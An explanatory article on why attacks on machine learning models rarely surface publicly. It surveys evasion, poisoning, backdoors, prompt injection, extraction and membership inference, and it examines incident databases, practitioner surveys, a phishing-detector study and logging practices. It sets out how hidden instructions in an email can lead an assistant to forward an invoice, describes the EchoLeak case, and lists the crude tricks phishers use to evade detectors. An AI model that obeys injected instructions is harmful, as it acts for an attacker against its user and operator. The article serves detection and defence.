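# Why attacks on machine learning models go undetected and unreported

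## What is an attack on a model, and how would the public learn of one?

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Spam filters, face recognition gates, fraud detectors and chatbots all run on such models. An attack on a model is a deliberate act that changes what the model does, copies it, or extracts protected information from it. Using a chatbot to write phishing emails is not an attack on a model, because the model is the criminal's tool rather than the target.

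Researchers showed in 2004 that an altered email could get past a spam filter, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks. The field has since grown, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. The public record of attacks on models in actual use is far shorter. Such attacks may be rare, or they may happen without outsiders hearing of them. To judge which, one has to know what an attack looks like to the victim and what must happen before the public learns of it.

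### Training, querying, and where an attacker can act

For example, a developer who wants a program to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs collects images X and their correct labels Y. The model is a function F with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written ω. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through the data until F(ω, X) ≈ Y, meaning that the model's answers on the training images roughly match the labels. The developer tests the model on images not used in training and then deploys it. People can then query the model by submitting a new image, and they get back a label, often with a confidence score.

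A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, works on the same principle. In pre-training, the examples are huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and the "label" is the next word. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Once the model is in use, the operator usually puts standing instructions (the system prompt) before the user's input, and may connect the model to web pages, documents or an email account.

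An attacker can act on a model's training data, weights, inputs, or outputs. Outsiders' access to these varies a lot. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems in industry. About 40% said that third parties could query their model, and about half said that third parties could see its outputs. Only 7.7% said that the model itself was public, and 6.6% said that the training data was.

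That makes training data sound safe, which is a little misleading. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, fewer than half used no data from public sources at all, and 48% of the whole sample fine-tuned models that came from somebody else. An attacker with no way into a company's dataset may still be able to edit a web page that ends up in it, or tamper with the model that the company starts from. (The survey dates from mid-2023, relies on what respondents reported about themselves, and leans towards Europe and North America, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.)

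### The kinds of attack, and what the victim sees

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A spammer does this by writing "fr3e m0ney" to get past a filter, and the victim sees a message in the inbox, just as when the filter is working normally. In the research literature, the alteration is often a mathematically optimised change to an image, too slight for a person to spot, but real attackers seem to succeed with simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Those 100 were found because the detector's operators send uncertain cases to human analysts, so the samples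 would not have included any page that fooled the detector outright.

*Poisoning* means planting or altering training data to make the resulting model behave as the attacker wants. A seller who posts hundreds of fake reviews, knowing that a shop will train its recommendation model on them, is poisoning that model. Some poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. In one early demonstration, researchers filled spam with words typical of legitimate mail, so that a filter that learned from it began to block real messages. NIST notes that the usual measures of accuracy will normally reveal such damage. Targeted poisoning changes the answers on a few chosen inputs and can leave the rest unchanged, in which case the model still passes the victim's tests.

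A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. For example, a door camera with a backdoor might admit anybody who wears a particular pair of sunglasses. Researchers have poisoned face recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. In the first demonstration, in 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The network learned to link the patch with that class, and afterwards put any image with the patch into it. A backdoor is designed to go unnoticed until the attacker uses the trigger, so the trigger must be rare in normal use. Otherwise users would run into the strange behaviour by accident and grow suspicious.

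*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of those from its user or operator. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it processes through the same channel. Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages, and one message contains, in white letters on a white background, an order to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The user sees a normal summary, and the only trace might be an odd item in the sent folder. In another form of the attack, the user is the attacker, as with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a developer's restrictions on a model's outputs. The victim is then the operator, who would have to look through the conversation to discover the attack.

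*Extraction* means copying a model's abilities by querying it and training another model on the answers. AI companies often call this a distillation attack. (NIST reserves "model extraction" for recovering a model's architecture or weights, and Grosse and colleagues use the term "model stealing".) For example, a start-up could buy access to a translation service, submit a hundred thousand sentences and train its own translator on the results. To the company running the service, the start-up would look like a customer. Grosse and colleagues compared 40 academic papers on such attacks with industrial practice. In most of the papers, the attacks needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, which a busy legitimate client can easily send.

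*Membership inference* means working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. Training reduces a model's error on its training examples, so its error tends to be lower on those than on new ones. The attacker submits a record he already holds and checks whether the error falls below some threshold. If the model was trained on the files of patients with a rare disease, a positive result indicates that the person in the record has the disease. The attack looks like one more query to the operator, and the patient it harms sees no sign of it.

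Finally, *theft of the weights* occurs when an employee copies the file to a drive or an intruder downloads it from a server. This resembles ordinary data theft, so conventional security tools may detect the break-in or the outgoing transfer. The theft doesn't affect the model, because the original file stays in place and works as before. It can also lead to other attacks, since evasion is much easier for someone who can inspect the weights.

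### Attack, incident and vulnerability

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. An attack is an attempt to exploit one. An incident is an event that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that protected information gets out, the system's answers become inaccurate, or authorized users can no longer use it. For example, a spam filter that cannot handle misspellings has a vulnerability. A spammer's misspelled email is an attack, and it causes an incident if it gets through.

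A vulnerability, an attack and an incident can each occur without the others, since attacks can fail and systems can break down without an attacker. Many of the "AI attacks" the public knows about are vulnerabilities. For example, NIST lists successful evasions of commercial malware detectors and of an email protection product, but adds that researchers carried them out as demonstrations and that no attacks in the wild resulted. The number of vulnerabilities also doesn't match the number of incidents, because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities.

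Definitions of an incident also differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026 version), a proposed format for reporting AI security incidents, requires it. The qualifying harms are injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Reporters must also state whether there is evidence that someone caused the event on purpose, because an event without an attacker is a fault and belongs elsewhere. Both requirements are reasonable for a reporting scheme, but the harm requirement excludes completed attacks that have not yet caused harm, such as an unused backdoor in a hospital's model.

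### Four steps to a public report

The public normally learns of an attack only if the attack leaves a record, someone notices something odd, someone recognises it as an attack, and someone makes it public.

For the email assistant, the record would be a log of what the system received, did and returned, and when. Then a bookkeeper has to wonder why an invoice went to a stranger. Somebody has to trace this to the white text in the message, even though it is easier to assume that the assistant made an ordinary mistake. Finally, the company, its supplier or an outside researcher has to decide to make the attack public. If any of these steps fails, the public may never learn of it.

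A record of an attack may also exist but be out of the victim's reach. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by how fast it disappears. The memory of the chips that run the model disappears first. Weights and training data last longest and often explain the most, but usually only the provider has them, and the provider may not be the victim.

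Visible harm can reveal an attack even without a log. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it kept learning from the people who talked to it. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours and Microsoft took it down. The posts were public, so anyone could see that something had gone wrong. Financial loss can also bring an attack to light. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. That evasion is on public record because it was part of a crime the authorities had reason to pursue anyway.

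Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack, is not among the four steps. NIST can report that attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter without naming any of them. But attribution probably affects what victims do. A company that knows who attacked it can close an account, go to court or call the police, and each of these tends to leave a public trace. If it doesn't know, it has little to announce except its own weakness.

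A small calculation shows how quickly the losses add up. Write r for the reporting probability, the chance that an attack which took place becomes publicly known. Let p₁ be the chance that the attack leaves a record, p₂ the chance that someone then notices something odd, p₃ the chance that someone who has noticed recognises an attack, and p₄ the chance that a recognised attack is made public. Then

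r = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

With chances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, r is 0.01. Out of 500 attacks, 250 leave a record, someone notices 50 of those, someone recognises 25 as attacks, and about 5 reach the public. So 99 attacks in 100 never reach the public, even though none of the four chances is below 0.2. Perfect record-keeping alone would raise the number of public reports from 5 to 10, while noticing every recorded attack would raise it to 25.

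The same arithmetic suggests that the attacks that become known are unrepresentative. Suppose that 50 of the 500 do visible harm, so that they are almost certain to be recorded and noticed. Each then has a 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, chance of being reported, and together they yield 5 reports. The other 450 yield 4 or 5 in total. A tenth of the attacks would then supply about half of the public record, and a reader of that record would conclude that attacks on models are usually conspicuous.

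All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, and it is not obvious how to do so. Bieringer and colleagues write that it is currently unknown how to monitor AI systems so as to catch the largest share of attacks with limited resources. In a questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers had a mean of 50, with quartiles near 25 and 75, and the researchers left the question out of their analysis because the answers were too uninformative.

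## How many attacks are on record, and how were they found?

Nobody knows how many attacks on models have taken place. Partial counts can come from reading public databases of AI incidents, asking the people who build and run models what they have seen, or searching a company's records for unreported attacks. The results vary widely. A keyword search of a well-known database in August 2022 returned fewer than ten results, while one month of web pages at a single security company gives a count between zero and 9,000, depending on what one counts.

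### Public databases

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine of the databases, which by their figures held more than 24,000 entries in total in July 2026. About two-thirds were in the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

But many of these entries have nothing to do with attacks on models. The comparison distinguishes four kinds of entry: ethical incidents, which are harms without an attacker, such as a hiring model that favours men; ordinary security incidents, such as a break-in at a server that runs an AI system; attacks on AI itself; and misuse of AI to attack something else, such as fraud with a faked video.

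The smaller collections include Huntr, a platform where registered users submit security flaws, and LVE, which gathers weaknesses of language models. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, publishes case studies alongside ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) presents an academic collection of 32 incidents.

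| Collection | Entries, July 2026 | Includes attacks on AI? | Other contents | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | over 16,600 | yes | ethical, ordinary security, misuse | press, research papers |
| Huntr | over 2,300 | no | ordinary security | users' submissions |
| AI Risk Database | over 2,000 | yes | none | users' submissions |
| AI Vulnerability Database | over 1,500 | yes | ethical, ordinary security, misuse | press, research papers |
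| AI Incident Database | over 1,500 | yes | ethical, ordinary security, misuse | press, research papers |
| Deepfake database | 200 | no | misuse | press |
| LVE | 136 | yes | ethical, ordinary security, misuse | press, research papers, users' submissions |
| Grosse and colleagues (2024) | 32 | yes | ethical, ordinary security | anonymous reports |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | yes | ethical, ordinary security, misuse | press, research papers |

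Seven of the nine include attacks on AI, but only the AI Risk Database is limited to them. Registered users submit its entries, and other people can reproduce them, so they are closer to vulnerabilities than to attacks.

To count the attacks in the mixed collections, someone would have to sort the entries. Bieringer and colleagues tested ChatGPT on this kind of sorting for their own reporting format and found it of limited use, although human readers largely agreed with each other. People would therefore have to do the sorting, which at five minutes an entry would take about 1,400 hours for the OECD's monitor alone.

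Even a perfectly sorted database would be limited by its sources. Six of the nine collections draw on press reports, and Bieringer and colleagues note that most of them rely on these rather than on reports from the organisations involved. An attack that reaches a database through the press has already passed all four steps to a public report, and the number of such attacks can't be used to work out how many others went undetected or unreported. *Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a short paper on a survey of practitioners, notes more mildly that the media cover incidents that had public impact or happened to come out, which gives "a somewhat biased picture of all threats".

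Five of the nine also take entries from research papers, which reflect what researchers choose to study. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021. Experiments used images in 63% of the papers, while only 5% of the papers dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where one would expect to find criminals. Only a fifth reported experiments on a real system. A database that collects such papers will therefore include many attacks on image classifiers, regardless of what attackers actually do.

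The same researchers also tried a shortcut. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, which then had over 1,600 reports, for two terms. "Evasion" gave 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" gave 6. But those are researchers' words. A journalist writing about the man who got past a face recognition service in a wig would have no reason to use either of them, so the search probably missed cases that were in the database all along. (The 1,600 reports of 2022 and the 1,500 entries of 2026 probably count different things, since the database files several press reports under one incident.)

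It is unclear how many of the cases on MITRE's short list are real attacks, though people often treat it as the list of real-world attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris took most of the case studies in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* from an earlier version of the list. They dropped cases for which they found no other detailed account and cases in which people had done all the work by hand, and they added some well-known papers that claim to be practical, for a total of eight case studies.

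By their own notes, three of the eight were academic demonstrations. In one, a patterned sticker on a hat hid the wearer from face recognition. In another, a noise fooled a voice login, and in the third, researchers copied a translation service for a single pair of languages. Three more were weaknesses that outsiders had found and disclosed to the companies affected. In one of these, they worked out which files the antivirus product Cylance treated as harmless and got malware past it by pasting in text from those files. In another, a face recognition company had left its training data and code open to anybody through a badly configured web service, which could have helped an attacker but isn't itself an attack.

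This leaves two cases. In 2011 Google presented evidence that Microsoft's search engine was copying its results, which Microsoft denied. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past the face recognition that a government tax office used to approve invoices, and stole $77 million. So one of the eight cases is clearly a crime against a deployed model. Raff and colleagues selected these eight from a longer list and excluded attacks that people had carried out by hand, such as Twitter users' poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. The exclusion makes sense for their purpose, which was to decide whether companies need models that withstand automated attacks. But a count of how often models are attacked should include those cases, and there may be many of them.

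### Asking practitioners

Surveys can uncover attacks that were never made public. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) used an anonymous questionnaire and describes its result as the first published estimate of machine learning security incidents that the media had not covered. The survey predates the release of ChatGPT and did not ask about prompt injection, so it is now mostly of historical interest. It is still worth examining in detail because any similar survey would face the same problems.

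The questionnaire had 32 questions. Before naming any type of attack, the researchers asked respondents whether they had encountered a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Those who had could describe it in a free-text box. The researchers recruited first through their own contacts and then by advertising on social media. Advertising worked less well than writing to people directly, so they joined online communities of machine learning practitioners and sent private messages. The 139 participants were unpaid.

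It is hard to tell which way this recruitment skewed the results. One of the communities belonged to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models against attacks, and its members presumably know more about attacks than most practitioners do. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had never come across the topic, or found it irrelevant to their work. Losing them probably raised the share of respondents who had seen an attack. On the other hand, one person declined for reasons of confidentiality and might have had an attack to report. And 56 of the 139 worked for organisations that were only starting to develop models or still getting them into production, so they had few or no deployed models to attack.

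In total, 24 respondents (17.3%) had encountered a circumvention. When the researchers read the descriptions, most of the 24 turned out to be something else or impossible to classify:

- 5 described an attack on a model (3.6% of all respondents).
- 9 left the box empty or wrote something like "no details" or "brute force attacks".
- 6 described data breaches, which the researchers assumed had nothing to do with machine learning, though they couldn't be sure.
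- 4 described ordinary security problems, such as intruders who used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Of the five attacks, three were evasion and two were poisoning. In one evasion attack, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two were image recognition errors that sent self-driving cars on dangerous paths, though the respondents doubted that anyone had caused these on purpose. The only detail given for one poisoning attack is that systems had been "retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, which a journalist probably could not have discovered, a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the work.

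The 3.6% depends heavily on how one counts the doubtful answers. Without the two car cases, it falls to 3 of 139 respondents, or about 2%. If all nine empty or vague answers were about attacks on models, it would rise to 14 respondents, or 10%.

The figure is also a share of people, not a count of attacks. Of the 24 respondents, seven had encountered one circumvention, six had encountered two, one had encountered three, two had encountered four, and eight had encountered more than four. That adds up to at least 70 circumventions. The researchers had only 24 text responses describing them, nine of them useless, so nobody knows what the rest were.

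More attacks came up later in the questionnaire, when respondents rated how relevant particular attacks were to them. Three gave their own experience as a reason for taking poisoning seriously. Another wrote about users who tried out different comments to find out which ones set off the company's abuse and spam filters, and then shared what they had learned. This respondent mentioned it under membership inference, although it is plainly an attempt at evasion. Grosse and colleagues report these answers separately and didn't add them to the five. So even within one questionnaire, the number of attacks depended on which question people were answering. (At least one of the later mentions came from a penetration test, an attack that a company orders on itself, so one shouldn't simply add them all up.)

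The researchers also tested whether an organisation's sector, size or years of using machine learning predicted whether its staff had met a circumvention. They found no relationship, but with only 24 positive answers they could easily have missed a moderate one. Respondents who had met a circumvention did work for organisations with more defences in place. The obvious explanation is that companies add defences after an attack, but the relationship could also run the other way. The defences on the questionnaire included documentation and incident response, and a company that has these is more likely to notice an attack. The survey may therefore partly measure how well organisations detect attacks.

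The collection of 32 incidents in the table above came two years later, when Grosse and colleagues combined earlier reports with newly gathered incidents. They found that many of the incidents came from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. They also complained that published accounts leave out too much about the company and its application for anyone to study the attackers' goals properly. Bieringer and colleagues list the collection as also covering ethical and ordinary security incidents, so it presumably contains fewer than 32 attacks on models.

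Only one of the nine collections uses anonymous reports as a source. Anonymity probably gets people to talk about things they would otherwise keep to themselves, but an outsider can't check an anonymous report or tell whether two of them describe the same event. Surveys and anonymous collections also depend on somebody having noticed the attack, so they miss attacks that the victim mistook for normal operation.

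### Searching for attacks nobody reported

Apruzzese and colleagues found so little in the AI Incident Database that they asked a cybersecurity company whether it ever saw adversarial examples, and went through its records. This study of phishing pages, which NIST describes, is a rare case in which researchers searched a commercial model's traffic for attacks instead of waiting for someone to report them.

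The company's detector looks at pictures of web pages. It consists of several image classifiers, which do things like recognising logos, comparing a page with known ones and spotting login forms. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explain how a commercial detector of this kind reaches a decision:

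1. The detector compares the page with stored pages of well-known brands. If it matches one of them exactly, it is the real site and passes.
2. Otherwise the detector calculates how confident it is that the page is imitating a brand.
3. If the confidence is high, the detector treats the page as phishing. If it is low, the page passes as harmless.
4. If the confidence is in between, the page goes into a queue for human analysts, whose verdicts the company then uses to improve the detector.

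Apruzzese and colleagues studied the pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, focusing on the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers independently checked screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples, stopping when they had 100, after 4,600 screenshots. The pages they discarded had caused uncertainty for other reasons, such as a new logo that was not in the detector's training data.

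The researchers chose in advance to stop at 100, so the actual finding is the rate, roughly one page in 46. If the other half of the queue was similar, the whole month contained about 200.

The researchers recorded 147 uses of eleven crude tricks on the 100 pages, so many of the pages combined two or more. The most common was writing the company's name in a different style (25 pages), followed by blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). The company's name was missing from 16 pages, the logo from 13, and both from 6. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Most of these tricks work because they stop the software from reading the text in the image, and phishers have used them for decades.

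None of this resembles the attacks in most research papers. In the standard method, the attacker computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's answer, and then changes the pixels that matter most. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of this on any of the 100 pages. They acknowledge that they can't rule it out without asking the people who made the pages, but it seems unlikely that anyone would need a gradient to come up with a misspelling like "Passwrd".

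However, the queue held no pages that had fooled the detector outright, as a successful gradient-based attack would. Blurring a logo may only leave the detector uncertain. So the study gives good evidence that crude attacks exist and partly work, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent. To check, somebody would have to examine a random sample of the pages that passed as harmless. This would be tedious, because they would find very few attacks among hundreds of thousands of mostly legitimate pages.

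The same paper has some independent evidence that skilled attackers don't need gradients. In a 2021 contest, participants received ten phishing pages and had to get each one past seven detectors by altering the page's code without changing how it looked on screen. Four teams managed all 70 combinations, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes a lot of queries. They switched to making careful changes by hand when they saw that a rival had needed only a few hundred. Expertise can therefore be enough, but the contest also rewarded teams for using few queries, which a real attacker may not care about. Looking at screenshots worked for finding attacks on an image-based detector, but it would have found none of the contest's evasions, because these detectors read code and the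 altered pages looked exactly like the originals.

Draganovic and colleagues give reasons to doubt that users would report the phishing pages that get past a detector. They obtained hundreds of pages from late 2022 that had fallen into the detector's middle range and that analysts had confirmed as phishing. Most were badly made. The researchers then showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Participants easily recognised some of the pages, but others fooled most of them, including people who worked with computers for a living. As the researchers point out, someone who recognises a phishing page will usually just close it. Someone who falls for it has nothing to report until the money is gone, and even then would report a fraud and would be unlikely to realise that a model had been attacked as well.

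### How the count changes with the question

Depending on what one counts, the queue of July 2022 gives very different totals:

| What one counts | Pages |
|---|---|
| All pages that the detector marked as uncertain | 9,174 |
| Pages that looked evasive, if the whole queue was like the half that researchers checked | about 200 |
| Pages that researchers actually identified as evasive | 100 |
| Pages that researchers could trace to a gradient-based method | 0 |

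In their introduction, Draganovic and colleagues cite the earlier study for the claim that a security company "had over 9k 'evasions' in just one month". The earlier study calls the pages in that count uncertain, and the researchers who examined half of them attributed only about 2% of that half to possible evasion. The larger number isn't absurd, because any phishing page that the detector fails to block has, in a loose sense, evaded it. But a reader who saw only the later paper would think that attacks on this detector were almost fifty times as common as the earlier study suggests.

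Definitions also matter when a model is one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines what a post contains, using the image and text classifiers that researchers like to attack. If a spammer doctored a picture so that it would fool the nudity detector, but Facebook blocked his fake account before he could post it, the detector's records would contain no trace of an attack. A count of attempts against the whole system would include his, but whoever made the count wouldn't know that it involved an adversarial example.

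The phishing study also allows a rough estimate of how much the databases miss. The two keyword searches of the AI Incident Database gave at most 8 results, for its whole history and the whole world. Even if all 8 had come from the roughly 200 evasive pages in that one company's queue in that one month, only 4% of those pages would have been reported. The true figure for attacks of this kind must be far lower. This isn't really a failure of the database, since nobody would want an entry for every phishing page with a blurred logo, but it makes the number of public reports close to useless as a measure of how many small, routine attacks there are.

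This ratio is not a reliable guide to other kinds of attack. A poisoned hospital model or a stolen set of weights is rarer and much more serious than a phishing page, and it may be more likely to become public once someone finds it. None of the work discussed here includes a search for such attacks like the one at the phishing company.

In principle, anyone can search for attacks that leave public traces. Hidden instructions on a web page are visible in its source code, and a model with a backdoor may remain available for download from a public repository for years. Outsiders can't search for extraction or membership inference this way, because these attacks consist entirely of queries that only the operator sees. Anti-phishing companies are unusual in that they expect hostile inputs and already pay people to review the doubtful ones. Apruzzese and colleagues could do their count because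 the company had kept the detector's usage logs and was willing to give them access.

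## Are the inputs and outputs of deployed models recorded?

Many operators record some of their models' inputs and outputs, but few seem to record enough to reconstruct an attack. Engineers usually set up logging to find bugs and track performance, so a log may include an answer's length and response time but not its text. Even a complete log may be gone by the time anyone suspects an attack.

### What an investigator would need

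For each request, a web server typically logs the time, the sender's network address, the page or service requested, the size of the response, and a code for success or failure. This log can help reveal many conventional attacks, in which an intruder might request a page that normal visitors never open. But queries to a model usually all go to the same address, and a successful attack gets the same success code as any other query. The attack differs in the content of the query and the answer, which the log doesn't include.

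*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists records that would help explain an incident involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends a similar set for applications built on language models. The table shows which attacks the main records could help reveal.

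| Record | Attacks it could help reveal | What an ordinary server log has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Full inputs | evasion, jailbreaks | the time of the request |
| Full outputs | successful jailbreaks, leaks of protected information | a success code and a size |
| System prompt in force | jailbreaks that contradict it, tampering with the prompt itself | nothing |
| Retrieved documents | prompt injection through an email or web page | nothing |
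| Tool calls, with their details | the actions that a prompt injection caused | at most, an entry in another program's log |
| Account details | extraction, membership inference, repeated attempts at evasion | a network address, which an attacker can change |
| Model version | a swapped model, a backdoor that arrived with an update | usually nothing |
| History of the training data | poisoning, backdoors | nothing, since training took place earlier and elsewhere |

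The table omits theft of the model's weights because conventional logs of file access and network traffic are the right place to look for it.

An investigator often needs several of these records. If the operator of the email assistant described earlier had logged only the user's request and the assistant's answer, neither would look suspicious. The investigator would need the email with the hidden instruction to see the attack, and would need the tool call that forwarded the invoice to see the attack's effect.

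EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how far one gets without such records. Researchers found that a malicious email could make this office assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues tried to work out the causes from public information. They could tell that hidden instructions had entered through the inbox and that Copilot's filters had not stopped them. But they couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. For that, they would have wanted the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, and the model's reasoning trace, which is the text that some models produce on the way to an answer. (Even a reasoning trace may not settle it, because these traces don't always match how the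 model actually arrived at its answer.)

Account details matter most for attacks such as extraction, which consist of many harmless-looking queries, because they show how many queries came from the same customer. If an attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, the operator would need payment details or other information that links the accounts.

Investigators need to know the model version because they will usually want to repeat the suspicious query. The answer may differ the second time because many models generate text partly at random, so Ezell and colleagues also want incident reports to include the settings that control the randomness. A bigger problem is that the provider may have updated the model without telling its customers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* therefore proposes "model version attestation", a timestamped and verifiable link between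 an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Without this link, an investigator outside the provider has to assume that the model they are testing is the one that produced the suspicious answer.

### How quickly the evidence disappears

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with the processor and memory and ending with archived backups. The ranking in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, mentioned earlier, adapts this "order of volatility" to AI systems. From the most to the least short-lived, its nine layers are:

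1. **The memory of the chips that run the model.** New data may overwrite it before a request has even finished. Recovering it usually takes equipment or software that someone installed before the incident.
2. **The assembled context**, meaning everything the model received for one answer, including the system prompt and retrieved documents. It normally disappears with the request unless the operator saves it.
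3. **Network traffic and tool calls in transit.** An investigator can recover these only if someone was capturing the traffic at the time.
4. **The memory of the host computer**, including the current state of the agent software. Existing forensic methods can copy it, but they are not yet good at making sense of the AI parts.
5. **Logs of requests and answers.** They are easy to recover if they exist, which is often the main difficulty.
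6. **The document store** that the model searches. It survives, but it changes whenever someone adds or removes a document.
7. **The agent's saved memory and its history of tool calls**, if the software keeps them.
8. **The weights**, including copies saved during training.
9. **The training data**, with the records of where it came from and how the developers used it.

For evasion and prompt injection, the best evidence is in the second and third layers. It survives only if the operator copies it into the fifth, so whether anyone can investigate depends on a decision the operator makes before the attack. Evidence of poisoning is in the last two layers, where there is more time to find it but the victim often has no access.

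The order is typical, but an operator's settings can change it a lot. If a company deletes its logs immediately, they last no longer than the context. A customer can also lose access to a model overnight if the provider retires it, even though the weights still exist on the provider's servers.

### What operators keep

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) tested which files are left behind by three popular programs for running models on a personal computer. The study was meant to help police investigate people who misuse such models, but the same files would be the first place to look for evidence of an attack on a model.

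Murtuza installed the August 2025 versions of LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp on Windows and on Linux, entered ten prompts in each, shut the computers down normally, and searched the disks. The results varied widely:

- LM Studio had kept all ten prompts and all the answers, with times, settings and the name of the model.
- Ollama had kept all the prompts typed at its command line, but none of the answers. Its history file also left out prompts that arrived from other programs.
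- llama.cpp keeps no history of its own. Murtuza recovered prompts that were part of the command that started the program, because the operating system saves such commands. In interactive mode, where the user types prompts one after another, nothing was left on the disk.

Ollama's gap matters most for attacks because its history file doesn't record prompts sent by other programs. If someone connects a local model to his inbox, a prompt injection in an email would not appear in that file. Ollama's separate server log may include the full text of prompts and answers, but only if the user has turned on a debugging option.

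Even LM Studio's chat history may not contain the exact text the model received, which an investigator needs, because the program inserts each prompt into a template before passing it to the model. LM Studio can display the final text in real time, but doesn't save it unless the user redirects it to a file.

Most people use models on someone else's servers, where the provider decides what to keep. Ezell and colleagues report that under its 2025 terms, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also both offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which the provider stores nothing by default unless the law requires it. If the customer doesn't keep its own copies either, there may be no record to investigate.

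Anthropic's longer retention period applied only to violations it had detected. This makes sense for privacy, but the records most likely to survive are then those of attacks the company already knew about.

How much a short retention period matters depends on how long attacks go unsuspected. Suppose an operator keeps logs for T days, and someone becomes suspicious of an attack after D days on average, with the same chance of suspicion arising on each day until it does. The chance that the logs of the attack still exist at that point is 1 − e^(−T/D). If logs are kept for 30 days, the chance is 95% when suspicion takes ten days on average, but only 28% when it takes 90. Nobody knows what D is for attacks on models. It is probably short for a jailbreak that a user boasts about online and very long for a backdoor.

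A company that builds a product on a model can also keep its own record of the traffic, using commercial tools such as LangSmith and Datadog's product for language models. *AI Trust OS* (2026) lists what such tools capture: traces of each step, test results, the amount of text processed, delays and, "in some configurations", the inputs and outputs. Recording the inputs and outputs is therefore optional, though they would reveal most attacks on a model.

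There seems to be no independent figure for how many organisations turn this option on. The nearest evidence comes from studies of logging instructions in program code. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of 110 open-source machine learning applications that found the most logging instructions in the training code and the fewest in the deployment code, where they would be most useful for catching attacks on a model in use. This is limited evidence of how much organisations record, because a single instruction can save every prompt, and companies' private code may differ. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) also examined logging instructions and found developers recording things like the learning rate and batch size, which are useful for improving a model but reveal little about who attacked it.

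### Reasons not to log, and compromises

Some operators have good reasons to record few inputs and outputs. People type medical, financial and other private details into chatbots, and EU data protection law generally forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A law firm or hospital may also have promised confidentiality, and may use a model only if the provider stores nothing.

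Logs are also a target because a record of every prompt and retrieved document puts an organisation's secrets in one place, including any passwords that employees have pasted into a chat. Logging to detect data theft could therefore make a later theft more damaging. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list secrets in logs as one way language model applications fail, and they include insiders who abuse their access to logs as possible attackers.

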